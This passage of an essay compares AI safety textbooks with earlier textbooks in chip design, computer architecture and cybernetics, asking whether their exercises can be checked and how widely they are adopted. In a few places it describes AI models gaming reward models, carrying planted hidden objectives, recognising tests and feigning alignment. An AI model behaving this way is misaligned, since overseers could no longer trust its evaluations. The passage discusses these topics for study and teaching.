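LaCroix supports the information axis with results from economics about agents who know more than their principals. A lawyer, for example, knows better than the client how hard the lawyer has worked. But an AI system may have no information about its own behaviour or abilities, or may be unable to exploit what it has as a lawyer could. Nyrup agrees that a lack of information causes many problems when people delegate tasks to AI, but doubts that the analogy with human agents extends much further. He warns that relying on it too heavily could lead people to treat AI systems as more human than they are.

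On the principals axis, Nyrup thinks the definition fits online privacy well, because a platform's owners and its users both delegate tasks to the same system and get very different things from it. He thinks it fits badly when the people harmed have delegated nothing, like artists whose work a company copied or the child in his mine example. Calling the whole class of cases "the value alignment problem", he writes, "seems to stretch the term too far". He would keep the name for problems with objectives and treat them as one part of a broader class of problems about delegation. He concedes this might be a quibble over terminology, but LaCroix himself dislikes imprecise language.

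Sutton and Barto also stretched a term, as they acknowledged, when they counted dynamic programming as reinforcement learning. The broader term was useful because the same equations and many of the same methods work whether or not the learner knows how its surroundings behave. LaCroix's definition should also be judged by whether it is useful. It probably is for opacity, because thinking about delegation at least makes people ask what a user would need to know before trusting a system. It seems less useful for the mine, because describing the child's death as a delegation problem adds no remedy to those already known from labour law and safety inspections. Nyrup does think LaCroix has found a real class of problems, and notes that Evans, Robbins and Bryson reached similar conclusions in 2025 by a different argument.

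### Can categories do the work of an equation?

Watson's success is one reason to think categories might unify AI safety, since he organised a subject with hardly any mathematics. Reinforcement learning also depended on categories, because somebody had to decide that a rat in a maze and an industrial controller both have states, actions and rewards before anyone could write down the value of a state. If categories of AI risk reflect real similarities, somebody may find the mathematics for them later.

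Good categories can also help people apply results from one problem to another. A chatbot that flatters its users and a game-playing program that scores points by exploiting a bug look unrelated, but a student who classes both as "proxy gaming" has reason to try a fix for one on the other. Shared categories would also let organisations count incidents in the same way. A scheme like the one in the *Atlas*, with matching headings for risks and remedies, can reveal a risk that has no known remedy.

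But none of these definitions and categories lets people work out as much as Bellman's equation does. Someone who has described a problem in terms of states, actions and rewards can calculate things that were not obvious before, and other people can check the calculation. Almost nothing follows from calling a risk "systemic". Watson's principles are more like the equation than like a list of risks, because they were claims about cells that could turn out to be false. Temin's virus was an exception to "DNA → RNA → protein", whereas a new AI disaster could at most fit awkwardly into "misuse, misalignment and systemic risks". Hendrycks does have an equation for risk, but his four sources of risk don't follow from it.

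LaCroix's scheme may have the best chance of becoming more than a list, because economists already have a mathematical theory of delegation. But much of that theory is about agents who exploit what they know, and Nyrup finds the analogy with AI weakest there.

AI safety can't simply adopt the notation of reinforcement learning either. If a chatbot is rewarded for users' approval, that approval becomes $R_{t+1}$ in Bellman's equation, and a policy of flattery could have a very high value. The equation would be correct even though the chatbot was giving bad advice, because no symbol stands for what the users really wanted. LaCroix's objectives axis is useful here because it describes the difference between what they wanted and the reward, which the mathematics leaves out.

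If no common vocabulary emerges, AI safety could resemble cognitive science in the 1980s. Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) explains thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues explain it through the strengths of connections between many simple units. Neither book was quite a textbook for beginners, but newcomers learned the rival approaches from them.

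The two vocabularies led to different explanations of the same facts. Young children often say "goed" when they mean "went". In Pylyshyn's terms, the child has learned a rule for the past tense and applied it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that made errors of this kind without being given a rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network also made errors no child would make, and that an adequate explanation still needed rules. A glossary could not have settled this dispute, because "rule" and "connection strength" referred to different things. Choosing either term meant making a claim about how the mind works, and later textbook writers generally had to teach both.

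The AI safety schemes are easier to reconcile on many points. Hendrycks's "proxy gaming", the "reward hacking" of the *Atlas* and a failure on LaCroix's objectives axis overlap almost entirely, much as "approximate dynamic programming" and "reinforcement learning" do. "Alignment" is harder to translate, because when LaCroix extends it to opacity and pollution, he is also arguing that alignment researchers should work on them.

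## Exercises and problems with checkable answers

Two students who have memorised the same definition of alignment can still disagree about whether a flattering chatbot is misaligned, but they have less room to disagree about a problem they have both solved. A physics student who knows only that force equals mass times acceleration can't do much with it. After working out how a stone falls and how a pendulum swings, the student can look at an unfamiliar machine and see which forces to write down. Kuhn called solved problems of this kind "exemplars" and thought scientists learned more from them than from explicit rules.

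Students who can check their answers can discover their mistakes without having to trust the author. People from rival schools of thought can do the same exercise and get the same result, even if they explain it differently. Exercises are also harder to abandon than definitions. An author can redefine a word in one sentence, but a course built around one kind of problem has software, equipment and assistants suited to it, and employers hire its graduates for the skills they learned from those problems.

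Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980) owed much of its influence to one ambitious exercise, in which students learned to design computer chips and Conway arranged for manufacturers to make them. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which means putting a very large number of transistors on one chip.

### Chips for students

Conway (2012) explains in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* that almost nobody outside the semiconductor industry could get a chip made in the mid-1970s. Conway was a computer architect at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC). In 1976 she began working with Mead, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), on a chip design method simple enough for people who designed whole computer systems but knew little about transistors.

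Chip layout was especially difficult. Each manufacturing process had its own rules, often 40 pages or more, for how wide the wires had to be and how far apart. In early 1977 Conway rewrote these rules as multiples of one length, λ (lambda), which depended on how fine the process was. A metal wire had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from the next one. Wires on the other two layers had to be at least 2λ wide. The new rules fitted on two pages.

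With a λ of 3 micrometres, a metal wire of the minimum width was 9 micrometres wide. On a finer process with a λ of 2.5 micrometres, the same drawing produced a wire 7.5 micrometres wide. The layouts took up more space than an expert's would have. But the number of transistors that fitted on a chip was doubling about every two years, so Conway thought designers would gain more by finishing early and moving to the next process.

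In June 1977, when hardly anyone had used the method, Conway suggested writing a book about it. She reasoned that if the book was comprehensive and full of good examples, it would "appear to reflect years of mature practice". Conway was the principal author, but they put Mead's name first because he was a well-connected professor and she was almost unknown. In *The MPC Adventures*, Conway (1981) told a conference that textbooks normally appear only after industry has widely adopted a method. *Introduction to VLSI Systems* was therefore written to create a consensus, but Mead and Conway deliberately made it look like a record of an existing one. Readers could hardly have known this from the text, but they could check whether the method worked.

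Lecturers tried out the book while Mead and Conway were still writing it. They used the first three chapters at Caltech and Berkeley in autumn 1977, and the first five at Carnegie Mellon and Washington University in St. Louis the next spring. Conway took a complete draft to MIT in autumn 1978 and taught a class of 32. The students had seven weeks of lectures and seven weeks to design something of their own.

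On 6 December 1978 Conway sent her students' 19 designs to PARC over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Her colleagues merged the designs to spread the manufacturing cost across them, and Hewlett-Packard made the chips, which reached the students about six weeks after the course ended. Jim Cherry's design, a memory that could mirror and rotate images, worked completely. Guy Steele designed an entire microprocessor for the programming language LISP, and it would have worked except for three small wiring errors.

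By tracing such failures in the students' chips, Conway found constraints that the method had not specified and topics missing from the draft textbook.

In 1979 Conway offered to have chips made for every university that taught the course. Dynamic Subspace's *Lynn Conway, the VLSI Revolution, and Hacking Pedagogy* (2024) quotes a later article in which she called this promise "the bait". A senior academic urged PARC's director to cancel the project, and said that Conway was "crazy" and would embarrass Xerox. The director let it go ahead. Conway's two accounts give these figures for the first three rounds:

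| Round | Institutions | Designers | Designs | Time from deadline to finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1978 | 1 | A class of 32 | 19 | About 6 weeks |
| Autumn 1979 | 12 | 124 | 82 | 29 days |
| Spring 1980 | 15 | More than 250 | 171 | About 6 weeks |

Making a prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months, but in 1979 it cost a few hundred dollars per design. According to Conway's breakdown, 58 of the 82 designs that autumn came from Caltech, Stanford and MIT, and three of the twelve universities sent none. By the following spring, all twelve had sent designs.

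About 12 universities taught the method in 1979–80, and more than 80 did in 1980–81. According to Conway, 120 universities around the world were offering courses within two years, and the book sold around 70,000 copies. Hewlett-Packard and the computer maker Digital Equipment also taught the method to their own engineers.

These figures come from someone with good reason to present the project as a success, and they don't isolate the effect of the book. Conway herself says that the first full explanation of the method was in her lecture notes for other instructors, not in the textbook alone. Her group also trained lecturers, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, soon put tens of millions of dollars into related research.

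Experts in each part of chip design thought Mead and Conway's simplified rules for their own part were too crude to work. Students' working chips settled the dispute, which the text alone could not have done. They proved that a student could use the method to build something, though not that it was the best method available.

### An equation for a disputed design

Conway lists David Patterson at Berkeley and John Hennessy at Stanford among the researchers who took up the new way of making chips. Both led teams building processors with a small set of simple instructions, an approach Patterson named RISC, for reduced instruction set computer. Many manufacturers had instead been adding complicated instructions, because each one did more work and a program needed fewer of them. Sceptics expected RISC machines to lose time carrying out the extra instructions.

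Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (1990) gave students a way to test this:

$$\text{CPU time} = \text{instruction count} \times \text{cycles per instruction} \times \text{clock cycle time}$$

A processor works in steps called cycles, which are timed by a clock. Suppose a program needs a million instructions on a complex machine, each instruction takes 6 cycles on average, and a cycle lasts 50 nanoseconds. The program takes 0.3 seconds. On a RISC machine with the same clock, it might need two million instructions at 1.5 cycles each, and would take 0.15 seconds. The sceptics would be right that the program needed more instructions, but it would still finish in half the time. The RISC machine would be slower only if it needed more than four million instructions.

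The equation is true by definition, since it only splits a running time into three factors. Engineers can measure each factor separately, and the product is in seconds, so anyone can check it with a stopwatch. In 1991 Dileep Bhandarkar and Douglas Clark of Digital Equipment compared their company's complex VAX machine with a RISC machine of similar internal organisation on nine standard test programs. The RISC machine needed more instructions, but the VAX took on average 2.7 times as many cycles in total. By then Digital was selling both kinds of computer.

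Hennessy and Patterson favoured RISC. They had spent a decade working on it, and DLX, the imaginary processor their readers studied, was a RISC design. This places the book towards the creating end. Even so, its main exercise could have produced results that contradicted their views, which made their opinions easier to trust. But the equation measured only speed, so a student who relied on it would have ignored power consumption, which later became one of the main limits on processor design.

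### What students do with the AI safety books

Hendrycks offers quizzes, discussion questions, slides and videos on his book's website. The two review questions in *Risk Decomposition*, which accompany part of his chapter on safety engineering, are about car crashes on icy roads, and neither requires a numerical answer. Students write that the risk equals the probability of a crash multiplied by its severity. They then suggest ways to reduce the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. The model answer is to grit the road, drive only when it is essential, and wear a seat belt.

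Questions like these are a sensible way to check that students understand the terms, and safety engineers from any school of thought would probably accept the answers. But a student could answer both questions correctly even if the terms were useless for AI.

The projects in Hendrycks's course are more ambitious. In 2025 its organisers highlighted several, including a way to detect attacks on groups of cooperating AI agents and a study of whether China could centralise its computing power by 2030. Participants choose their own question, which is good preparation for research, but two people can finish the course without solving any of the same substantial problems. In Conway's class, everyone had to produce a layout that obeyed the same two pages of rules.

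The *Atlas* relies heavily on discussion. In their second application on Manifund, Grey and Segerie reported that facilitators from 13 university groups had asked for discussion guides and printed copies. They offered to improve their facilitator guides if donors gave €94,000 for a year's work, and to pay facilitators to run groups if donors gave €134,000. They judged each chapter mainly by asking students how well they understood it and whether they would recommend it. Newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7, against a target of 4.5.

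Ratings can show an author where readers got lost, but they are much less useful for showing whether readers understood correctly or whether the chapter is right. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie himself warned in his 2024 draft chapter on strategies that working on AI safety "can lead to an illusion of understanding", and a student with that illusion would presumably rate the chapter highly.

LaCroix's three axes suit a different sort of exercise, in which a lecturer describes a case and asks whether it involves a problem with objectives, information or principals. Nyrup's objection about the child in the mine would be an excellent answer to such an exercise. Philosophy students learn a lot from arguing about these cases, but they can't settle a disagreement about the mine by building something.

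### A problem from the safety engineering chapter

The fourth chapter of Hendrycks's book contains the best material for a calculation. His disaster risk equation adds up the risk from every hazardous event $h$:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_h P(h) \times \text{severity}(h) \times \text{exposure}(h) \times \text{vulnerability}(h)$$

$P(h)$ is how likely the hazard is to cause an accident, and severity is how harmful it is in itself. Exposure is how much people come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them.

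Most of Hendrycks's risk equation was already standard in the study of earthquakes and floods. Florida International University's *Step 1* traces the equation to a 1994 work by Blaikie and colleagues, who multiplied hazard by vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* adds exposure as a third factor. Hendrycks splits hazard into probability and severity and applies the result to AI.

The equation can be useful even when nobody knows the total risk. If a company halves the number of people who rely on a flattering chatbot, and a warning halves the harm to each of the rest, the risk falls to a quarter of its original level. Checking that answer would require measuring the harm before and after. Hendrycks doesn't specify units for severity or vulnerability, and he says the equation is meant to show which way the risk moves, not to be "mathematically rigorous".

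When a factor has no units, a writer can easily change its meaning by accident. Hendrycks first defines vulnerability as how susceptible people are to harm. A page later, he matches it to research on robustness, which reduces the vulnerability of AI systems to attack. The two kinds of vulnerability may be related, but a number for one can't replace a number for the other.

Hendrycks also suggests dividing by people's ability to recover, which makes the risk of an existential catastrophe "astronomically large or infinite". If the risk is infinite, halving the probability of the catastrophe leaves it infinite, so readers can't use the equation to compare two ways of preventing the disasters that concern him most.

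Nines of reliability are easier to test. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines. If $p$ is the probability that it works on any one occasion, the number of nines is:

$$k = -\log_{10}(1 - p)$$

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes failures ten times rarer. Hendrycks thinks it is often reasonable to assume that another layer of defence removes about 90% of the remaining risk, which adds one nine. His examples of such layers are training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and using other AI systems to watch it.

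Suppose people make a million harmful requests, and three defences each stop 90% of what reaches them. The first lets through 100,000, the second 10,000 and the third 1,000. The system fails once in a thousand attempts, so $k$ is 3.

This assumes that a request that gets past one defence is no more likely than any other to get past the next, but a clever request might get past all of them. If the second and third defences each stop only half of what reaches them, 25,000 requests succeed. The failure rate is then 0.025, and $k$ is only about 1.6. The company would believe it had three nines but would have 25 times as many failures as it expected.

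Hendrycks's three example defences also don't all address the same hazard. Refusal training stops people who ask for something harmful, while the artificial conscience is for a system that harms people in pursuit of its own objective. The second hazard doesn't require anyone to make a harmful request, so refusal training does nothing against it and shouldn't count as a nine. A good exercise could ask students to find this problem. Hendrycks gives them some help by warning that layers can interact and that safety engineers consider simple models of this type outdated for complex systems.

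A company could disprove the answer of three nines by testing the complete system and counting failures. If it tried about 3,000 randomly chosen requests and none caused a failure, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. For five nines, it would need about 300,000 requests. More reliable systems therefore take longer to check. Arief (2024), in *Developing Safe Cyber-Physical Systems for Safety-Critical Applications*, reports running simulations for about a month to compare vision models with an accuracy of 99.99%.

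However, people who attack AI systems search for a request that works and then share it, rather than choosing requests at random. A count from last month's tests can show that a system has fewer than three nines (99.9% reliability), but not that it will still have three once attackers have studied it.

### Technical exercises outside the textbooks

Problems with definite answers are easier to find in technical courses and books. In their Manifund application, Grey and Segerie mention ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, among programmes that focus on mentorship, hands-on engineering and research. They hoped the *Atlas* would prepare people for such programmes, not replace them.

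ARENA's participants spend several weeks writing code, often in pairs. In one exercise, they give a small language model a random sequence of words followed by an exact copy. The model predicts the copy much better than the original, and the participants look for the components responsible. Whatever their views on AI risk, they can check their answer by switching those components off and running the model again. If its predictions are as good as before, they have probably chosen the wrong components.

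Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers the method developers commonly use to make language models more helpful. The publisher, Manning, dates the 312-page print edition to July 2026, and Lambert has been posting chapters online since 2024. *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, lists a 12-hour video course and a simple code base with suggested exercises. Lambert recommends the book to people with a degree in computer science, so its readers start with much more knowledge than Hendrycks assumes.

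In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they will prefer. The usual formula is:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for answers $A$ and $B$. If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, people should prefer $A$ about 73% of the time. A student can check this against comparisons left out of the reward model's training data.

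The exercise can be checked, but a student could do it all correctly and still end up with the flattering chatbot. According to the online edition's list of changes, Lambert added material in January 2025 on overoptimisation, which happens when training a model to score higher with the reward model makes its answers worse. His readers can therefore learn how the method fails as well as how to carry it out.

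*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, has the most exact standard for a right answer. It comes from a neighbouring subject, the testing of aircraft, cars and other automated systems, and brings together methods from several fields in one framework for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. A bookseller's entry for MIT Press' *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) lists 442 pages and a publication date of about 10 November. Speakers at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, had already used the book's algorithms to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and pointed out that a free PDF was available.

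Students begin with a specification, such as "the two aircraft never come within 150 metres of each other", and a model of disturbances such as wind. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025) distinguishes three goals. The first, falsification, is to find any simulated flight that violates the specification. The other two, which are harder, are to find the most likely such flight and to estimate how often violations happen. Stanford's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* includes falsification and estimating the probability of failure.

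Suppose near misses happen only in violent gusts, which affect one flight in 10,000. A student who simulated ordinary flights would waste almost all of them, so it is quicker to simulate 1,000 flights that all meet a gust. If 20 end in a near miss, the failure rate in gusts is 2%, and the rate for all flights is 2% of one in 10,000, or two in a million. Another student can repeat the calculation, and a meteorologist can check whether gusts are really that rare. The answer could still be wrong if near misses also happen in calm weather, but people would know to look for evidence of that.

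### Looking for a working chip

It is much harder to say what would count as evidence of alignment. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote in a draft chapter that AI safety "lacks clear feedback loops", because it is easier to measure how fast a system runs than how truthful it is. We can check whether an aircraft keeps its distance, but nobody has written a comparable specification for good advice, let alone for a future system that never tries to take control from people.

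Researchers have found ways around part of this difficulty. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied overoptimisation by using one reward model in place of a human judge. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The scores from the imitations kept rising, while those from the original model rose at first and then fell. The experiment had a correct answer because the researchers had decided in advance to treat the original model's scores as the correct ones.

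An experiment at Anthropic came even closer to a classroom exercise. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the reward models used to judge it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Like Conway's students, the teams learned within a limited time whether they had succeeded, and one team's failure was also informative.

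I think these experiments refute the strong version of the objection, that nothing in alignment can be checked, because students can already practise on problems where somebody knows the answer. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, also provides quick feedback when its makers have agreed on the right answers. The weaker version of the objection still holds, because a working chip was good evidence about other chips, while these results may not be good evidence about other AI systems. Marks and colleagues planted the objective they asked people to find, and a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might be vaguer or better hidden.

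A chip also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Some AI models can recognise a test, so a good result may mean that a model is safe or only that it knew it was being tested. Deceptive alignment would be the extreme case, because the most dangerous system would produce the most reassuring result. An instructor can still teach students to look for signs of this, but can't give them an answer key for a real system, whereas Hennessy and Patterson's readers could check their answers with a clock.

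The comparison with Mead and Conway also involves access. Before 1979, most people who wanted to design a chip had no way to get it made, and Conway's project mattered largely because it changed that. The one team that failed to find the hidden objective could only send the model questions, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. Companies rarely give outsiders this much access to their strongest models. Students can do the same kind of exercise on a small open model, as Conway's students did on a shared chip, but they may have to rely on others to tell them whether the lesson applies to large models.

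## From publication to classrooms

Conway ran her own course and trained other lecturers to teach it, but few textbook authors can do this. Most depend on teachers they have never met to choose the book, and on departments to pay those teachers and give their students credit. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) was clear, had plenty of exercises and found readers in many countries, yet universities set up few lasting departments of cybernetics.

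### Ashby's readers and the missing departments

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948 and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A thermostat and the human body both regulate temperature by correcting errors, and cyberneticians hoped to explain both with the same concepts. Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wrote his textbook for biologists and social scientists who thought they would have to learn electronics and advanced mathematics before studying the subject. He assumed only elementary algebra and put answers to the exercises at the back.

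His best-known result, the law of requisite variety, shows how much a reader could work out from so little. Suppose a doctor treats six diseases with two drugs, and neither drug has the same effect on any two of the diseases. However the doctor prescribes, one of the drugs must go to at least three diseases, and those patients will end up in at least three different conditions. If there are $D$ possible disturbances and $R$ possible responses, the number of different outcomes, $O$, has a lower limit:

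$$O \geq \frac{D}{R}$$

The doctor would need at least six drugs to bring every patient to the same healthy condition. Anyone can check this by drawing a table, whatever they think of cybernetics, so a lack of problems with definite answers was not why the field failed.

It didn't fail for lack of readers either. A Russian translation of Ashby's book came out in 1959, and a free edition has been online since 1999. In 1961 Ashby moved to the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, one of the few American centres where students could specialise in cybernetics. The laboratory closed in the mid-1970s.

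Historians have several explanations for the shortage of cybernetics departments. Ronald Kline, in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), emphasises that researchers meant very different things by "cybernetics", and that popular excitement about thinking machines damaged its reputation among scientists. Ashby defined the subject very broadly, as dealing with ways of behaving and not with things. But breadth can't be the whole explanation. Statistics also applies to nearly everything and has many departments, partly because other departments send their students there.

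In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Andrew Pickering describes how the leading British cyberneticians mostly worked outside universities. Ashby worked in mental hospitals until late in his career, Stafford Beer in the steel industry and then as a consultant, and Gordon Pask at his own small company. They could publish and even become famous, but they had few doctoral students and no posts to offer them.

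The laboratory at Illinois also relied on American military grants. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which stopped the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Stuart Umpleby, who studied at Illinois, blames the laboratory's decline largely on this change. It probably explains the timing better than the outcome, because the artificial intelligence laboratories at MIT and Stanford also relied on military money and survived. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, later wrote that he chose it partly to avoid association with cybernetics. A young researcher with similar interests could therefore join a rival field with better prospects.

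A more positive account is that cybernetics disappeared as a separate field because it succeeded. Control engineers, neuroscientists and computer scientists took the parts they wanted and no longer needed the name. One surviving department, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, teaches "engineering cybernetics", which is largely control engineering.

The Soviet Union is the most useful case for choosing between these accounts. Soviet officials denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s but later embraced it, and by the 1960s the state was paying for whole institutes. Slava Gerovitch, in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), finds that the word had by then become so fashionable that it meant very little. Soviet cybernetics was at least as vague as the Western kind, but it had posts and buildings. This suggests that the number of departments depended more on money and jobs than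 on intellectual unity, though it doesn't explain why Western universities were unwilling to pay.

Ashby's readers came from many disciplines and mostly went back to them. The same could happen to Hendrycks's readers. In autumn 2025, Edson posted *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* to a mailing list for European political scientists to recruit academics for the Center for AI Safety's course. A political scientist who took the course might teach a week on AI the following year while still working in a politics department.

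### Counting students

The authors of the AI safety textbooks, or their organisations, supplied all the main adoption figures.

| Book | Date of the figure | Students | Where they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlas* | Early 2025 | Over 400 | Four programmes, listed below |
| Hendrycks | June 2025 | Over 500 | The Center for AI Safety's online course |
| *Atlas* | 2026 | Over 1,000 | Worldwide, with no breakdown |

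Grey and Segerie gave the first figure in their second application on Manifund and said that the *Atlas* had reached these students in just six months. They broke it down as follows:

| Programme | Kind | Students | Connection with the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | Bootcamp | 250 a year | Segerie founded it |
| Turing Seminar, ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm | Accredited university course | About 100 a year | Segerie is head teacher |
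| AI Safety Collab | Online course with local groups | About 80 | None apparent |
| University of British Columbia (UBC) | Student group's course | 30 to 50 | None apparent |

These figures add up to between 460 and 480, but the two largest are annual totals. Either the *Atlas* had reached somewhat fewer than 400 people after six months, or the count included students who were still to come. The difference is small, and there was no need to exaggerate, since a few hundred students was already a respectable number for a new text with one full-time employee and no marketing budget.

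About three quarters of the students were in programmes that Segerie had founded or led. Grey and Segerie described the adoption as "largely organic", with course organisers finding the text and choosing it on its merits. That description fits UBC, where an organiser called the text the best and most up-to-date introduction available and the group decided to use it again, but it is an odd way to describe the Turing Seminar, whose head teacher was assigning his own book.

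The later figure of over 1,000 comes from Segerie's CV and is probably a running total, because 350 new students a year from ML4Good and the Turing Seminar alone would account for much of the increase. Without a breakdown, nobody can tell whether the share of students in independent courses has grown.

The figure for Hendrycks's book comes from *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a message from a programme manager at the Center for AI Safety to an online group of researchers. The figure covers only the organisation's own course, which was about a year old. It leaves out people who downloaded the free book or listened to the audiobook, and students whose lecturers used the book without telling anyone, so the real readership must be larger, perhaps much larger. But "taught" may include people who dropped out early, as many did in Grey's discussion groups.

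LaCroix's publisher sells his book through the ordinary academic market, and there seems to be no public count of the courses that use it. LaCroix has less reason to produce one because he has no donors who want to know how many students use the book.

The newest way to study Hendrycks's book is open to many more people. On 13 October 2026, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, announced a free introductory course on Coursera, a large commercial online learning platform. Hendrycks describes the course as an abridged and updated version of the textbook, in three modules: what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance. In early December the course was less than two months old, so any enrolment figure would mostly reflect curiosity about it.

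The chapters on safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics and collective action most clearly distinguish the textbook from other introductions. None of them has its own module in the abridged Coursera course, though the course's three modules may include some of the material. If the course reaches far more people than the book did, Hendrycks's list of risks could become much better known than the frameworks he wanted people to use to think about those risks.

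### Who pays for the courses

For an accredited course, a university approves the syllabus, assigns a teacher and awards credit. Once the course is in the catalogue, the department may keep it going after the original teacher leaves. A free programme, such as a bootcamp or reading group, can start within weeks but lasts only as long as somebody is willing to organise and fund it.

The Turing Seminar is the only accredited course in the authors' figures. Both ENS schools are public institutions, so the French state ultimately supports much of the teaching. According to Segerie's CV, the European Commission funds ML4Good, which organisers have repeated more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety offers its online course free. The student group at UBC could use the *Atlas* at no cost because Open Philanthropy and Manifund donors had already paid for the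 writing.

Grey and Segerie said they chose to set up the *Atlas* as a non-profit project and did not intend to support it by selling anything. This helps a student group with no budget, but it also means that extra readers bring in no extra money. A commercial publisher can use sales of a popular textbook to pay for the next edition. In early 2025 the authors asked for at least €47,000 to keep the project alive for six months.

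Free teaching materials may matter as much as the free text. Camille Berger, who helped lead the Turing Seminar while the *Atlas* was still in development, wrote on the Manifund page that the facilitation guide "did most of the heavy-lifting". CeSIA also helps organisers design a curriculum and offers certificates that carry both its name and theirs. Participants usually have to read the textbook to earn a certificate, which gives organisers who want to offer one a reason to assign the *Atlas* rather than a list of papers.

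Teachers can use a book without agreeing with all of it, so adoption figures don't measure agreement. Alejandro Acelas was planning to use material from the risks chapter at a machine learning bootcamp, but he objected to how Segerie had presented two biology studies in a talk based on that chapter. In one study, chatbots had described to students every step in ordering a deadly pathogen, but Segerie hadn't mentioned that the plans contained critical mistakes and would not have worked. Acelas still preferred giving such a talk to leaving it out, provided participants also heard other perspectives.

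### What other teachers assign

University teachers with no connection to the textbooks have mostly assigned research papers. The clearest example is a Harvard graduate course in autumn 2025, because its teacher had publicly praised Hendrycks's book. The syllabus, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), required papers and reports but no textbook. For the week on training language models, students read five papers, all from 2022 or later.

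Barak's students also learned by repeating experiments. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, reports that 274 people filled in an interest form. To get in, applicants had to reproduce a published result on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Students later had to recreate one of five papers with a small change of their own, such as trying the method on a different model. Barak reimbursed groups up to about $500 for the final project.

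The teaching assistant for the Harvard course wanted assignments that were hard to do but easy to check, and found that asking students to recreate a paper's main graph worked fairly well. The course therefore took its exercises directly from research, which partly made up for the shortage of checkable problems in the AI safety textbooks. The course received an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 in Harvard's official evaluation (2025), compared with 3.99 for the department.

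Even without a textbook, the students still depended on authority. Guests who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind gave many of the lectures, and Barak works part-time at OpenAI, as he disclosed in the syllabus. Some students wanted more time to question the speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. With a textbook, a second teacher can at least read the author's opinions and disagree with them.

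Other courses follow a similar pattern:

- Stanford's introductory course works mainly through computer science publications, with quizzes and a final project.
- At the University of Pennsylvania, the reading list by Roth, in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, for what appears to be autumn 2026, combines recent papers with classics on how to add up people's preferences, including one by the economist John Harsanyi from 1955.
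- In UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025), eight pieces of homework make up 40% of the mark, and students use AI tools in class to code a neural network from scratch.

Roth defines the field's scope in yet another way. He begins with the problem that people want different things, which is closer to LaCroix's axis of principals than to anything in the *Atlas*'s chapter list. Even if he admired one of the three textbooks, he could hardly have built this course around it.

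The most detailed account of an independent course is *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), which describes a seven-week graduate course that 35 students took in 2024 at a science and engineering university in Japan. The first two weeks covered machine learning, and the rest covered alignment, evaluation and governance. Students did no programming. In groups of five or six, they chose a risk, worked out how to test for it, proposed a remedy and wrote a short paper on their work. The teachers suggested articles and blog posts as reading.

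Tan and colleagues also looked at published syllabi from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions. They found that most of the university courses had the same three parts: how AI works, what can go wrong, and how to evaluate it. They cite the 2023 alignment survey by Ji and colleagues but none of the three AI safety textbooks. They had little chance to teach from the textbooks, which were barely out in 2024, but they were still adding references in August 2025, more than a year after Hendrycks released his textbook.

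Their course does share a vocabulary with other introductions. It distinguishes outer alignment, choosing the right objective to train for, from inner alignment, whether the trained system pursues that objective. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week curriculum from the student group MIT AI Alignment, devotes a week to each. The *Atlas* covers much of the same material under "specification" and "generalization". Teachers on different continents had evidently found some common structure in papers and online posts without a textbook. This supports the view that the *Atlas* recorded a division of the subject that people were already teaching.

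The *Atlas* also competes with the kind of reading list it was meant to improve on. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which started in November 2026 with places for 10 to 12 people, followed BlueDot Impact's curriculum rather than a textbook.

This handful of syllabi can't show how common the textbooks are in universities. Most of the courses are for graduate students, who would read some papers even in a settled field. Teachers who publish long reading lists may also be the least interested in using a textbook. Introductory textbooks are a more natural fit for undergraduate courses, but there is much less evidence about those.

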